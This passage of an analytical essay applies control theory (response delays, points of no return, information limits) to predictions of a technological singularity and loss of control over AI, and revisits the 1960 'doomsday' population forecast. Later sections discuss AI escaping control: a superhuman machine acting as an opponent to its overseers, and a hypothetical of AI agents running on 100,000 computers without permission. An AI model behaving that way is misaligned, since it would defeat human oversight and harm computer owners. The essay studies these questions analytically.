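At that average, the 1,155 generations needed for a doubling take about 100 seconds. The true doubling time is somewhat shorter, because the delayed neutrons that arrive soonest contribute most to growth. Fermi measured a doubling about every minute. Delayed neutrons make growth about fifty times slower than in the calculation without them, although the multiplication per generation is the same.

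Operating the pile was therefore leisurely. The operators pulled out the last cadmium strip, waited a few minutes for the reaction to reach the desired level, and pushed the strip back to about the balance point, where k was 1. They then moved it a centimetre or two once in a while, mainly to make up for changes in air pressure. With one of the strips a centimetre from the balance point, the reaction took about four hours to grow by a factor of 2.7. Fermi credited the delayed neutrons with making control easy even without automatic regulation.

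The pile also had safety rods that weights would pull in if the reaction exceeded a set limit. These rods ended the first run at half a watt, by the Nuclear Museum's figure. Ten days later the team ran the pile at 200 watts. Doubling every minute, the reaction could have climbed from half a watt to 200 in under nine minutes, which is fast by most standards but slow enough for people to watch.

Delayed neutrons no longer keep growth slow enough for operators to control if k rises above about 1.0065, because prompt neutrons can then sustain the growth alone. At a k of 1.0075, the power of a graphite reactor would double in less than a second. Raising k from 1.0006 to 1.0075 increases its excess over 1 about twelvefold, but would make growth roughly eighty times faster.

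Amodei proposes a waiting period for new AI models, which would slow research much as delayed neutrons slow a nuclear chain reaction. Older models, which don't have to wait, correspond to prompt neutrons.

### How long a response can take

Balancing a stick on a fingertip shows the effect of delay. A short stick falls faster than a long one, while the person's reaction time stays the same. In *Respect the Unstable*, the control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) calculated that the task gets much harder when the stick is shorter than about a foot and a half.

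The simplest equation for such a task is

dx/dt = px(t) − cx(t − τ)

Here x is the deviation, or how far the quantity is from where people want it. Without correction, the deviation grows at rate p. People correct it in proportion to its size, with strength c, but each correction takes effect only after a response time τ.

Any c greater than p would bring the deviation back to zero if there were no delay, but a delay means that people are always correcting an old deviation. Suppose a factory district exceeds its pollution limit by 100 tonnes a year, and the excess doubles every two years. If regulators take three years to act, a response designed for 100 tonnes arrives when the excess is 283 tonnes. They could respond more strongly next time, but then their measures would keep taking effect for three years after the excess had disappeared, and cut pollution too far below the limit.

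When the delay is long enough, no strength of correction works. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, proved that this happens once τ reaches 1/p. Proportional correction can therefore succeed only if

pτ < 1

The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ p, so the delay has to be shorter than 1.44 doubling times. For a deviation that doubles every two years, as the number of transistors does in Moore's law, the limit is about 35 months. For one that doubles every four months, the limit is a little under six months. Four months is close to METR's estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons since 2023, although a time horizon is not a deviation that anyone is trying to correct.

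Those limits apply only to the weakest corrections that still outpace the growth. Stronger corrections tolerate less delay, as these results from the formula of Kunisch and Rodrigues show:

| Strength of correction | Longest delay, doubling every 2 years | Longest delay, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times p | 32 months | 5.4 months |
| 2 times p | 21 months | 3.5 months |
| 5 times p | 9.7 months | 1.6 months |

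This is a problem for anyone who responds to a late start by acting more forcefully. A correction of five times p would shrink a deviation quickly if it took effect at once, but with a one-year delay it would turn a deviation that doubles every two years into growing swings in both directions.

The formula also gives different response times for the earlier cases. The reaction in Chicago Pile-1 doubled about every minute, so its operators had nearly a minute and a half to respond. With prompt neutrons alone, they would have had 1.7 seconds. Slammer would have left administrators about 12 seconds, even if they had been able to correct it in this way.

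### The point of no return

A prompt response can still be too weak. Suppose that an invasive plant covers x hectares and spreads at rate p, and that a crew can clear at most U hectares a year. With the crew working at full effort,

dx/dt = px − U

The plant gains px hectares a year and loses U. The crew makes progress only if px is smaller than U, so x must be below U/p. At exactly U/p, the crew can keep the plant from spreading but can't reduce it. Above U/p, the plant spreads however hard the crew works. The "point of no return" can therefore be defined exactly as x = U/p.

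If the crew clears 10 hectares a year and the plant doubles every two years, the point of no return is 28.9 hectares. Starting at half that area, the crew removes the plant in two years. Starting at 28 hectares, it needs about ten years. If the plant doubles every four months, the point of no return is only 4.8 hectares. Delay lowers both points of no return, because the plant keeps spreading while the crew gets organised. With a delay of six months, the crew has to decide to act before the plant covers 24 hectares in the slower case and 1.7 hectares in the faster one.

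The point of no return depends on the size of the crew as well as on the plant. Twice as many workers can clear twice the area, but an uncleared plant grows to twice the area in one doubling time. Doubling the crew therefore moves the deadline back by only one doubling time, which is two years for the slower plant and four months for the faster one. As a result, a late response to fast growth takes much more effort.

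Stein points out that such limits apply to every unstable system with bounded means of correction. The bound can be on how fast people or machines can act as well as on how much they can do. Sweden's Gripen fighter, which was unstable by design, crashed during an early test flight in 1989 because its control surfaces could not move as quickly as the control system required. Engineers redesigned the system, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons before another redesign succeeded.

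At the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986, operators let a reactor reach a state in which its controls were too weak and too slow. The European Nuclear Society's *A Nuclear Reactor* explains that common reactors have properties that help to stabilise them without the control rods. The Chernobyl reactor was stable at full power, but at low power more steam strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. Regulations required at least 30 control rods in the core, but the operators had left only six to eight.

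When steam began to build up, the automatic controls inserted three banks of rods at maximum speed, but that was not enough. Stein estimated that the power was doubling in less than half a second. It may have peaked at 100 times the reactor's rated capacity. Stein thought that an automatic shutdown could have saved the plant even quite late that night if the operators hadn't disabled the circuits that would have triggered it. Later investigations make this less certain, because the rods had graphite sections that briefly strengthened the reaction as they entered the core.

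### How much people need to know

People also have to know roughly how large the deviation is. Suppose inspectors know only that it lies between 0 and 8 units. If they learn nothing new for one doubling time, the possible range grows to between 0 and 16. A reliable test of whether the deviation is above 8 cuts the range back to a width of 8. If they get such results less often than once per doubling time, their uncertainty keeps growing, and eventually they can't tell how much correction is needed.

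The *data-rate theorem* gives the minimum rate of information needed to stabilise an unstable linear system. For a deviation that grows at rate p, the minimum is p ÷ ln 2 bits per unit of time, or one bit per doubling time, where a bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely outcomes. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) extended the theorem to unreliable connections. *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues, 2016) showed that the minimum doesn't depend on the method of control. Making the deviation shrink as fast as it would otherwise grow takes two bits per doubling time.

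These are tiny amounts. A deviation that doubles every two years requires half a bit of information a year, and one that doubles every four months requires three bits, while a single letter in a computer file usually takes up eight. When several deviations grow independently, their requirements add up, according to the formula in Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg's *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*. Even a hundred deviations that each double every four months would need only 300 bits a year, less than forty letters of text.

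When people lose control of a technology, the problem with their information is usually that it is wrong, late or about something else, and rarely that it contains too few bits. METR, for example, warns that its tests can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If two AI models are both above 16 hours, one may be far more capable than the other without the tests showing it. A report on those results could contain millions of bits and still not show this difference.

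The absence of a signal can also be informative. If a working smoke alarm is quiet, there is probably no fire. Khojasteh and colleagues analysed a sensor that sends a message only when the controller's error reaches a set size, so the message's timing carries information as well as its contents. With a short enough delay, the system stayed stable even when the sensor sent very little data. This advantage disappeared once the delay reached one doubling time. A rule that companies must report serious incidents works in a similar way, but only if they report promptly and the absence of a report means that nothing serious has happened.

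### Ways around the limits

People who can predict a system's behaviour can base their corrections on forecasts instead of old measurements. Kunisch and Rodrigues calculated each correction from a forecast of the system's state when the correction would take effect. They proved that this can stabilise a system despite a known delay, even where delayed correction without a forecast would fail.

This method has a weakness because forecast errors grow too. An error in measuring today's deviation grows by a factor of e^(pτ) before the correction takes effect. With a delay of one year, the factor is 1.4 if deviations double every two years and 8 if they double every four months. Misjudging the growth rate can cause a larger error. If forecasters expect a quantity to double every five months but it doubles every four, they will predict that it grows to 28 times its present size in two years, when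 it will actually grow to 64 times.

Preparing for an event requires less foresight than predicting it. Before 2020, scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and developing the mRNA technology that some COVID-19 vaccines later used, though nobody knew when a pandemic would come. Similarly, administrators who had installed Microsoft's patch before the Slammer outbreak didn't need to predict its date.

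The limit of 1.44 doubling times applies when people want to hold a quantity near a chosen level and may overshoot. If they can shut the process down for good, they only have to do so before it causes unacceptable damage. An alarm that goes off at 1 percent of the dangerous level leaves 6.6 doubling times to shut it down. That is 13 years for a process that doubles every two years, 27 months for one that doubles every four months and less than a minute for Slammer.

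Chicago Pile-1 could be very safe in this respect because any one of its cadmium strips was enough to stop the reaction. The Slammer worm had no central switch. AI resembles both, because a company can stop a training run on its own computers but can't recall a model that strangers have downloaded. Switching a technology off also doesn't help people who want to keep using it but change its direction.

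Controllers may also speed up. NASA's experimental X-29 aircraft was so unstable at some speeds that a small change in pitch would double in about an eighth of a second. Stein compared flying it by hand to balancing a foot-long stick. Computers kept it stable by adjusting its control surfaces 80 times a second, and it completed 374 test flights without an accident. If the response time shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, pτ stays the same and faster growth makes control no harder in this respect.

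The X-29's pilots, however, depended completely on the computers, and the aircraft carried three digital control channels and three analogue backups. Its stability margins were still too small to meet the usual military standards, so it flew under an exemption. Regulators who relied on automatic systems would be similarly dependent. They could choose the rules but couldn't review each decision before it took effect, and they would have no slower method to fall back on if the system failed.

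Bottlenecks limit how fast a government can respond, just as they limit research. If monitoring takes two months and passing a law takes ten, instant monitoring only cuts the total from twelve months to ten. A government could save more time by passing a law in advance that sets out what happens when a measurement crosses a threshold. Officials would then only have to carry it out.

A more basic objection is that societies are not linear systems. They don't have a single deviation that grows at a constant rate, or a single controller who responds in proportion to it. A linear model can still be a reasonable approximation near an equilibrium. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), researchers have shown that the data rate needed to hold a nonlinear system at an equilibrium follows from its linear approximation there.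 The result doesn't extend to some other goals, such as returning the system to equilibrium from far away.

Far from balance, the linear model can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. It leaves out limits on growth, such as the network capacity that Slammer exhausted. Growing harm may also alarm the public and increase the effort available for control. If the crew in the plant example is winning at the start and grows in proportion to the plant, it never reaches a point of no return. But effort can also fall, for example when a growing industry spends its profits lobbying against restrictions.

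These formulas are therefore useful for checking whether an argument about speed makes sense, but calculating a deadline for governments from them would be a mistake. Someone who says that a technology is moving too fast to control should be able to give its doubling time, how long a response takes and how much people can do.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

The delay limit depends on the growth rate, not on the size of the quantity. If deviations double every two years and people respond within one year, the product of growth rate and delay, pτ, is 0.35. After the technology doubles ten times, its yearly gains are about a thousand times larger, but pτ is still 0.35. People who respond fast enough to control exponential growth at the start will therefore still be fast enough later. Control may take more effort, though, because a 1 percent error also becomes about a thousand times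 larger. People can then lose control if their means don't grow with the technology, even if they respond fast enough.

If the growth rate itself keeps rising, a fixed response time eventually becomes too long. With a response time of one year, proportional correction works only while deviations take more than 8.3 months to double. Suppose they first take 24 months to double and each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The first five doublings then take 24, 18, 13.5, 10.1 and 7.6 months. People can keep control through the first four, but not through the fifth, which starts after about five and a half years. At that speed, no strength of proportional correction works.

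Growth may take a long time to reach the limit. If a growth rate starts at 2 percent a year and rises by a tenth of a percentage point every year, people with a response time of five years stay within the limit for 180 years. Growth may also never reach the limit. If each generation of chips needs six months in a factory, and doubling times therefore never fall below six months, people who can respond within eight months can keep up indefinitely. People who need a year would lose control before the doubling time fell to six months.

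## Whether the prediction is coherent

If doubling times keep shrinking while people's response time stays the same, control eventually fails. Technology could therefore accelerate and escape control at once, so the common definition of the singularity doesn't contradict itself. But a prediction can be defective in other ways before anyone compares it with the facts. A coherent one passes four tests:

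1. Its parts are consistent. "The shop will open at nine and stay shut all morning" fails.
2. Its terms have a definite meaning. "Technology will reach a new level" fails until somebody explains what a level is.
3. Evidence could count against it. A prophecy that comes true in secret, with no effect on anything, fails.
4. A person could have grounds for it without knowing what people will invent. A forecast of the exact design of the best battery in 2050 fails, because anyone with good grounds for it would more or less have invented the battery already.

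A coherent prediction can still be false. I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century, but none did.

### A literal singularity, a metaphor or nonsense

A trilemma published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2023 challenges the beliefs that a technological singularity is likely to happen soon and that people should act to make it benefit humanity or at least do no harm. Both beliefs depend on the term "technological singularity", which has either a literal meaning, a metaphorical meaning or no meaning. The author finds all three options unacceptable and concludes that researchers should drop the concept.

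Taken literally, a singularity is a point where a mathematical function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. A literal technological singularity would exist only in a formula, like the singularity in a simple formula for water spiralling down a drain. That formula gives the water's speed as a constant divided by its distance from the centre. If water 10 centimetres from the centre moves at 2 centimetres a second, water a tenth of a millimetre from the centre should move at 20 metres a second, and at the centre itself the formula gives no finite speed. Real water doesn't behave this way, because the formula leaves out friction, among other things.

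This is right, but few people who predict a singularity need growth to be infinite. In a reply to his critics, Chalmers defined the singularity as a rapid rise to far more than human intelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. The trilemma's author rejects this middle position, in which growth becomes extremely fast but stays finite, arguing that anyone who gives up infinite growth is using "singularity" metaphorically and has to answer the objections to that meaning.

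"Machines will become a thousand times faster within four years" is an ordinary claim about a large number, not a mathematical singularity or a metaphor, and it would matter a great deal if it were true. Engineers handle a similar case with cracks in metal, where the standard formula for stress near a sharp crack gives infinity at the tip. The real stress stays finite because the metal deforms, but engineers still use the formula successfully to work out which cracks will break an aircraft wing. Loss of control likewise requires only growth that is too fast for people to respond to, not infinite growth.

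In the metaphorical sense, a singularity is a technological change that transforms civilisation. The usual argument for it is that technology has been accelerating for a long time, that this acceleration will probably continue for some decades, and that by then it will have radically changed people's bodies, minds and societies. One objection is that the data fit a logistic curve as well as an exponential one. Philosophers say that such data *underdetermine* a hypothesis, because they are also compatible with a rival.

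A hypothesis that is underdetermined by the evidence is unproven, but it can still be coherent. Around 1600, astronomers could believe with Copernicus that the Earth circles the Sun, or with Tycho Brahe that the Sun circles the Earth and carries the other planets with it. Both systems were coherent, and both put the planets in the same places in the sky, so observing those positions could not show which was right. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the tiny yearly shift in a star's position that the Earth's motion causes, which Tycho's system did not predict.

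The author goes further and suggests that the metaphorical claim is probably false, since natural growth always levels off and technology should too. But the author admits that fitted logistic curves tend to put the ceiling too low and depend on the forecaster's choices, and a high ceiling would leave room for radical change before growth levels off.

The author's second reason to expect a slowdown is that general intelligence may consist of many separate abilities, some of which nobody has begun to study. Each new ability would need its own research, including work on how it interacts with the rest. This may be true, but it is again a reason to think the prediction is wrong, which assumes that the prediction has a meaning. Thorstad's criticism is similar. He first defines the hypothesis clearly, as the claim that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent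 than the average human, and then attacks its assumptions about growth.

The objection also doesn't address two important versions of the prediction. Good and Chalmers argue from what capable designers could do rather than by extrapolating a trend, so the quality of the historical curves matters much less to their argument. Vinge predicts ever shorter intervals, which would fit neither an exponential nor a logistic curve. Five doublings in a row, each clearly faster than the last, would support his claim over both alternatives.

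The remaining option is that the term means nothing. The author argues that nobody could then show claims about a singularity to be false, which would make them pseudoscience by the philosopher Karl Popper's standard. But Popper proposed falsifiability as a mark of science and allowed that an unfalsifiable claim can be meaningful. For example, "Somewhere in the universe there is a planet made of gold" is easy to understand but impossible to refute. Vinge's version is falsifiable anyway, because he said what he expected to see if no singularity was coming.

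Many uses of the word are still too vague. In *Singularity*, a 1998 mailing-list discussion, the economist Robin Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson pointed out that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen but didn't include them in the concept. If Hanson was right, the concept contained neither acceleration nor loss of control. Hanson later used the word himself for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends, including the Industrial Revolution. The trilemma's author compares this to Humpty Dumpty, who made words mean whatever he liked. That is a little harsh, because a writer may define a word as he pleases if he sticks to the definition. But it is a mistake to take evidence for Hanson's singularity as evidence for Vinge's.

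Dropping the word might therefore be a good idea, but it would not refute the predictions. Doctors once diagnosed "dropsy" in people with swollen legs. They stopped using the term when they learned that the swelling could come from the heart, the kidneys or the liver. The patients were still ill, and their doctors could now say more precisely what would happen to them.

### Predicting knowledge that nobody has yet

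In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history. He was criticizing the belief, which he attributed to Marx, that history follows laws that reveal its future. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, so no scientific method can predict the course of history. Popper thought he had shown this "for strictly logical reasons", as *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him.

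The second premise rests on the idea that people can't know today what they will first find out tomorrow, because knowing it today would mean they had already found it out. A physicist who described X-rays in 1890 and explained how to make them would have discovered them five years before Wilhelm Röntgen did.

This applies only to the content of discoveries. If it applied to everything about the growth of knowledge, nobody could ever have grounds for predicting that technology will accelerate. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that a chip would hold about 65,000 components by 1975, and the industry came close, though he could not have described all the manufacturing methods that made this possible. A forecast of the pace of progress can rest on how fast people have made discoveries so far, how many researchers there will be and how much equipment they will have.

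Popper also accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. An article in Mises Wire mentions the objection that Marx, Popper's own example, described tendencies and never claimed that they were inevitable. If that is right, Popper's argument would not apply to Marx. For the same reason, it would not apply to someone who writes that AI will accelerate if companies keep adding chips and if each improvement makes the next one easier.

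Popper's argument still causes a problem for predictions of runaway growth. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and observing a single process doesn't show when those conditions will change. As Popper put it, careful observation of one caterpillar won't help anyone predict its transformation into a butterfly. The history of technology is also a single process. Forecasters can do better by studying causes that operate in many places, such as the returns to research in different industries, but they have no guarantee that useful ideas remain to be found.

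The other problem is more serious because it concerns control. Predicting that people will *never* be able to control a technology means predicting that nobody will ever invent a way to control it. In 1700 nobody could stop lightning from setting church towers on fire. Anyone who predicted then that nobody ever could would have been wrong within about fifty years, when Benjamin Franklin proposed the lightning rod. Claims that control will be lost permanently are therefore much harder to justify than claims about a particular year, which forecasters can assess by looking at the means of control that people already have or could soon build.

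### Whether forecasts fail past a certain point

Vinge thought that forecasts would fail more drastically. He reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations now led to things they could not imagine. In a 2007 post for MIRI, an AI research institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the strongest version of this view. It holds that the future is completely unpredictable after a superhuman mind is created, because a person would have to be as intelligent as that mind to know what it will do, just as a person has to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

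In this strong form, the claim conflicts with the prediction that people will lose control, because that prediction is about the world after superhuman minds arrive. Someone who knows nothing about that world can't know whether people will be powerless in it.

The strong form is also wrong about chess. Yudkowsky replies by imagining a game between the world champion Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster. An amateur trying to guess the next move will guess whatever looks best to an amateur, whichever player is moving, but can still expect Kasparov to win. This expectation has content because Kasparov might draw or lose. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport in a strange city can't predict a single turn, but she can be fairly sure that they will arrive.

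Both predictions depend on knowing what the person wants. If Kasparov were trying to lose, the amateur's forecast would be useless, however well the amateur understood his strength. People disagree about what goals superhuman machines would have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 1998 that the machines' creators would choose those goals, so the creators' values would be a good guide to the outcome unless somebody made a serious mistake. But people who expect a loss of control mostly do so because they think such a mistake is likely.

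Some predictions about a machine don't require knowing its goals. Hal Finney (1998), a programmer, suggested that even if people were like ants beside the new minds, they might still predict some of their behaviour, as ants do with humans. Ants probably don't predict anything, but his point holds for people. A machine needs energy and has to obey the laws of physics, whatever its goals.

Vinge soon gave up the strong claim. Vinge (1998), in his contribution to the mailing-list discussion *Singularity*, claimed only that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and thought the real disagreement was about timing. Of several outcomes, Vinge thought the most likely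 was a very abrupt takeoff from networks of many small computers. He ranked second the outcome of no singularity, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of their software.

The weaker claim is compatible with predicting a loss of control. However, Vinge's list of outcomes groups the case in which no singularity happens with the case in which nobody can recognise it. If a singularity could happen without being recognisable, evidence could not test the prediction, since an uneventful future would fit it as well as a dramatic one.

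### Prediction without control, and control without prediction

Even if all forecasts failed, people would not necessarily lose control, because prediction and control are different abilities. For example, astronomers can predict that the Moon's shadow will pass over Luxor, Egypt, on 2 August 2027, but nobody can prevent it.

A thermostat works the other way round. Suppose it switches the heating on when a room falls below 19.5 degrees and off when it rises above 20.5. It has no weather forecast and no information about guests or open windows. It responds only to the current temperature, and the room stays near 20 degrees as long as the heating is powerful enough and acts quickly enough. The owner can't predict when the heating will come on next Tuesday but can predict the temperature of the room.

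So controlling an outcome doesn't require forecasting everything that affects it, but it does make the outcome predictable, at least within the chosen bounds. If nobody could predict anything about a future technology, nobody could be sure that the controls would hold. Vinge made the stronger claim that control would certainly fail, so he needed separate arguments, such as the one about the prisoner that talks its way out of house arrest.

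Those arguments depend on the idea that a machine, unlike the weather, could act as an opponent. A thermostat can cope with weather that nobody foresaw, because the weather doesn't change to exploit its weaknesses. An opponent who studies the defences may choose an unforeseen move because the defences don't cover it.

The chess example therefore supports Vinge's claim about control even though it undermines his claim about prediction. An amateur playing Kasparov can be very confident that he will lose without knowing any of the moves in advance. If a machine is much more capable than the people who oversee it and pursues an outcome they want to prevent, they could have good reason to expect to fail. The conflict over outcomes is essential, because Kasparov's skill would not threaten the amateur if they were on the same team.

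### The three accounts that Yudkowsky separated

Yudkowsky wrote his 2007 post because people kept mixing up three ideas under the name of the singularity. He gave each one a modest core claim and a strong claim:

| Account | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from their own past. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. |
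| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds more intelligent than humans will make the future far stranger than new gadgets would. | Nobody can predict anything about that future. |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | More intelligent minds can improve intelligence further, which creates positive feedback. | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the result is superintelligence before physical limits intervene. |

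According to MIRI, the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends the present form of Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines, contradicts both other accounts. She makes a precise prediction about a period that is supposed to be unpredictable, and she assumes that machines thinking far faster than people will improve technology at the pace people set.

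The second conflict is between a constant doubling time and a shrinking one. At Kurzweil's pace of one doubling a year, a billionfold increase takes thirty years. Suppose instead that superhuman machines take over after the first few years. If the first doubling after that takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, a billionfold increase takes less than two years from when the machines take over. The same quantity can't grow in both ways over the same period.

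These theories conflict with one another, but that doesn't make any one of them incoherent. People who combine Kurzweil's date, Good's mechanism and Vinge's unpredictability do contradict themselves. For example, they can't consistently say that the singularity will arrive in 2045 on a smooth curve and that it will come through an explosion that breaks the curve.

The strong version of Good's account also needs an assumption about time. If every improvement leads to 1.01 further improvements, the number of improvements per generation doubles after about 70 generations. That would be an explosion if a generation lasted a day, but slow, steady growth if it lasted a year. Yudkowsky supplied this assumption by adding that progress would speed up from the pace of human nerve cells to that of transistors. Any step that stayed slow, such as chip production, would weaken it.

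None of Yudkowsky's six claims is about control. A smooth curve of technological change, a strange future and a rapid intelligence explosion are each compatible with people keeping control or losing it. The phrase "beyond human control" in the common definition therefore can't come from combining the three accounts.

### Advice to steer something uncontrollable

Many people who predict a runaway also give advice on how to guide it. This looks like a contradiction, because if nobody can control what is coming, there is no point in recommending a better way to bring it about.

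Vinge's 1993 essay both predicts uncontrollable technological acceleration and gives advice about it. He compared the acceleration to an avalanche, which starts with something small however large it becomes, and wrote that people can choose how to start it.

The avalanche shows why the contradiction is only apparent. At many ski resorts, patrols set off small avalanches with explosives before the slopes open, choosing the time, the place and roughly the size. Once the snow is moving, nobody can stop it. It still makes sense to say that patrols should control avalanches, because that advice applies to the hours before one starts.

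If people can influence technological acceleration until a certain date but not afterwards, a prediction that they will lose control is consistent with advice to act before then. People who give both the warning and the advice ought to say when they expect that point of no return, since the advice is useless to anyone who reads it too late.

The other solution is to make the prediction conditional. A passenger who tells the driver "if you don't brake, we'll leave the road at the next bend" is predicting an accident and trying to prevent it. If the driver brakes, the passenger was not wrong. Warnings about AI often have this form. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described a risk of losing control and asked for tools to prevent it.

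A conditional prediction can be impossible to disprove, because if nothing goes wrong, the person who made it can always say that people must have taken enough care. The condition therefore has to be something others can check, such as whether a driver brakes before a red sign, rather than whether people become wise enough.

Some of Vinge's advice is consistent even without a date, because he thought that people could not stop the singularity but might influence what it would be like. To do so, they would still need some idea of what their choices would lead to. Bostrom pointed out that if people could know nothing about the world after a singularity, they would have no reason to prefer one way of bringing it about to another. Complete unpredictability would therefore undermine the advice even if people had a great deal of control.

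### A repaired statement

A coherent version of the prediction has to replace "technology" with something measurable. The best measure depends on which feedback loop the forecaster has in mind. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that better software can drive alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. A measure of software would miss much of what happens in the last two. *Training efficiency* is a suitable measure for the first. It doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to the same score on the same tests. At the threefold yearly growth that Cunningham and colleagues used, it doubles about every seven and a half months.

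Here is one version, with numbers and dates that a forecaster could replace with others:

> Suppose that by 1 January 2029 the United States and China have no enforceable agreement to limit AI research. Then by the end of 2032 training efficiency will have doubled five times in a row, with each doubling taking at most three-quarters as long as the one before. In 2033 no action open to the two governments will prevent AI agents from running on at least 100,000 computers without the computer owners' permission, although the same actions would have been enough if every doubling had taken eight months.

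The acceleration is easy to check. If the first doubling takes 8 months, the next four can take at most 6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5 months, so all five take at most about two years, compared with 40 months at a constant pace. If the governments have made no agreement and no such run of five doublings has happened by the end of 2032, the statement is false.

The final clause, about what would have happened at the slower pace, connects speed with control. Without it, both halves of the statement could come true for unrelated reasons, for example if research sped up and the governments also fired all their computer-security staff. Suppose the number of unauthorised computers tends to grow in step with training efficiency, and the governments respond in proportion to the excess, with a delay of six months. At one doubling every eight months, a response can work if its delay is at most 11.5 months, so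 six months is fast enough. During the fourth of the shrinking doublings, that limit falls below five months, and the governments are too slow. A forecaster who accepts the statement has to defend assumptions like these, each of which a critic can challenge separately.

The claim that no action would be enough is harder to test. If the number passes 100,000 while the governments do nothing, that doesn't show that the agents are uncontrollable. The governments could partly test the claim beforehand by releasing harmless agents on a closed network and measuring how long their staff take to remove them. Quick removal would be evidence against the prediction, but only weak evidence if the real agents were likely to be more capable than the test agents.

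A forecaster can have grounds for the statement without knowing which training methods researchers will discover. But she has to predict that nobody will invent a much better way to find and remove unauthorised agents before the end of 2033. If she made both dates 27 years later, the five doublings would have more time to occur, but she would also have to predict that nobody would invent such a method in the extra 27 years.

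## Predicted runaways that did not happen

Forecasters have predicted dates for runaway growth before, and many of those dates have passed. The most precise was Friday, 13 November 2026. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois reported in *Science* that the world's population would become infinite around that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. A month before the date, Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) put the population at about 8.3 billion.

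### A date for infinite population

Von Foerster and his colleagues started from a difference between people and fruit flies. Flies in a bottle compete for food, so they multiply more slowly as the bottle fills. People can talk to one another, and a larger population may cooperate better against hunger, disease and other dangers. The three therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with the size of the population. They fitted this assumption to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and got

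N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola described earlier. Each doubling takes about half of the time left before the final date. In 1960 the formula allowed 34 years for the next doubling, and in 2020 only three and a half.

The exact day was a joke. The 0.87 in the predicted date points to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. The margin of error was five and a half years in either direction, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. But the fit was serious work, and the formula typically missed historical population estimates by only about 7 percent.

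Demographers and mathematicians wrote to *Science* to call the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026*, 2026). One of them, Harold Dorn, predicted that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time (quoted in The Week, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). It took longer to fail than he predicted. The economist Javier Birchenall points out in an essay that the paper's hyperbola beat the standard projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which kept underestimating growth (described in Nautilus, *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity*, 2026).

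The table compares the formula with later estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Growth rate in the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

The formula's good agreement with the actual population before the 1990s was partly luck. IBTimes UK puts the peak growth rate at about 2.3 percent in 1963, when the formula required only 1.6 percent. The population kept growing faster than the formula required until the mid-1970s, and by 1975 it was 13 percent above the formula's prediction. The prediction then grew faster than the population but took about twenty years to catch up. A George Washington University reading list includes a 1987 note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". SciTechDaily dates the end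 of the agreement to around 1993, whereas Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found the population still ahead in 1994. By recent population estimates, the formula overtook the actual population in 1994 or 1995.

The population matched the formula for thirty years after its growth rate had begun to fall, so anyone who checked only the number of people would have thought the forecast was coming true. The error was visible much earlier in the growth rate, which by 1980 was clearly falling when the formula required it to rise.

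Biology alone would eventually have stopped hyperbolic population growth. Critics pointed out that a population can't double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy, but the formula doesn't break that limit until 2025. From about 2002, however, it required the whole world to grow faster than Kenya did around 1980, when Kenya's population was growing by nearly 4 percent a year, one of the fastest rates any country has recorded.

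Growth slowed long before it reached either limit, because the feedback had reversed. Von Foerster and his colleagues had expected better living conditions to raise the growth rate, and for a long time fewer child deaths did raise it. But as people became richer, moved to cities and got access to contraception, and as more women went to school and took jobs, couples chose to have fewer children. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Popular Science that von Foerster described population growth correctly just as that description stopped being true.

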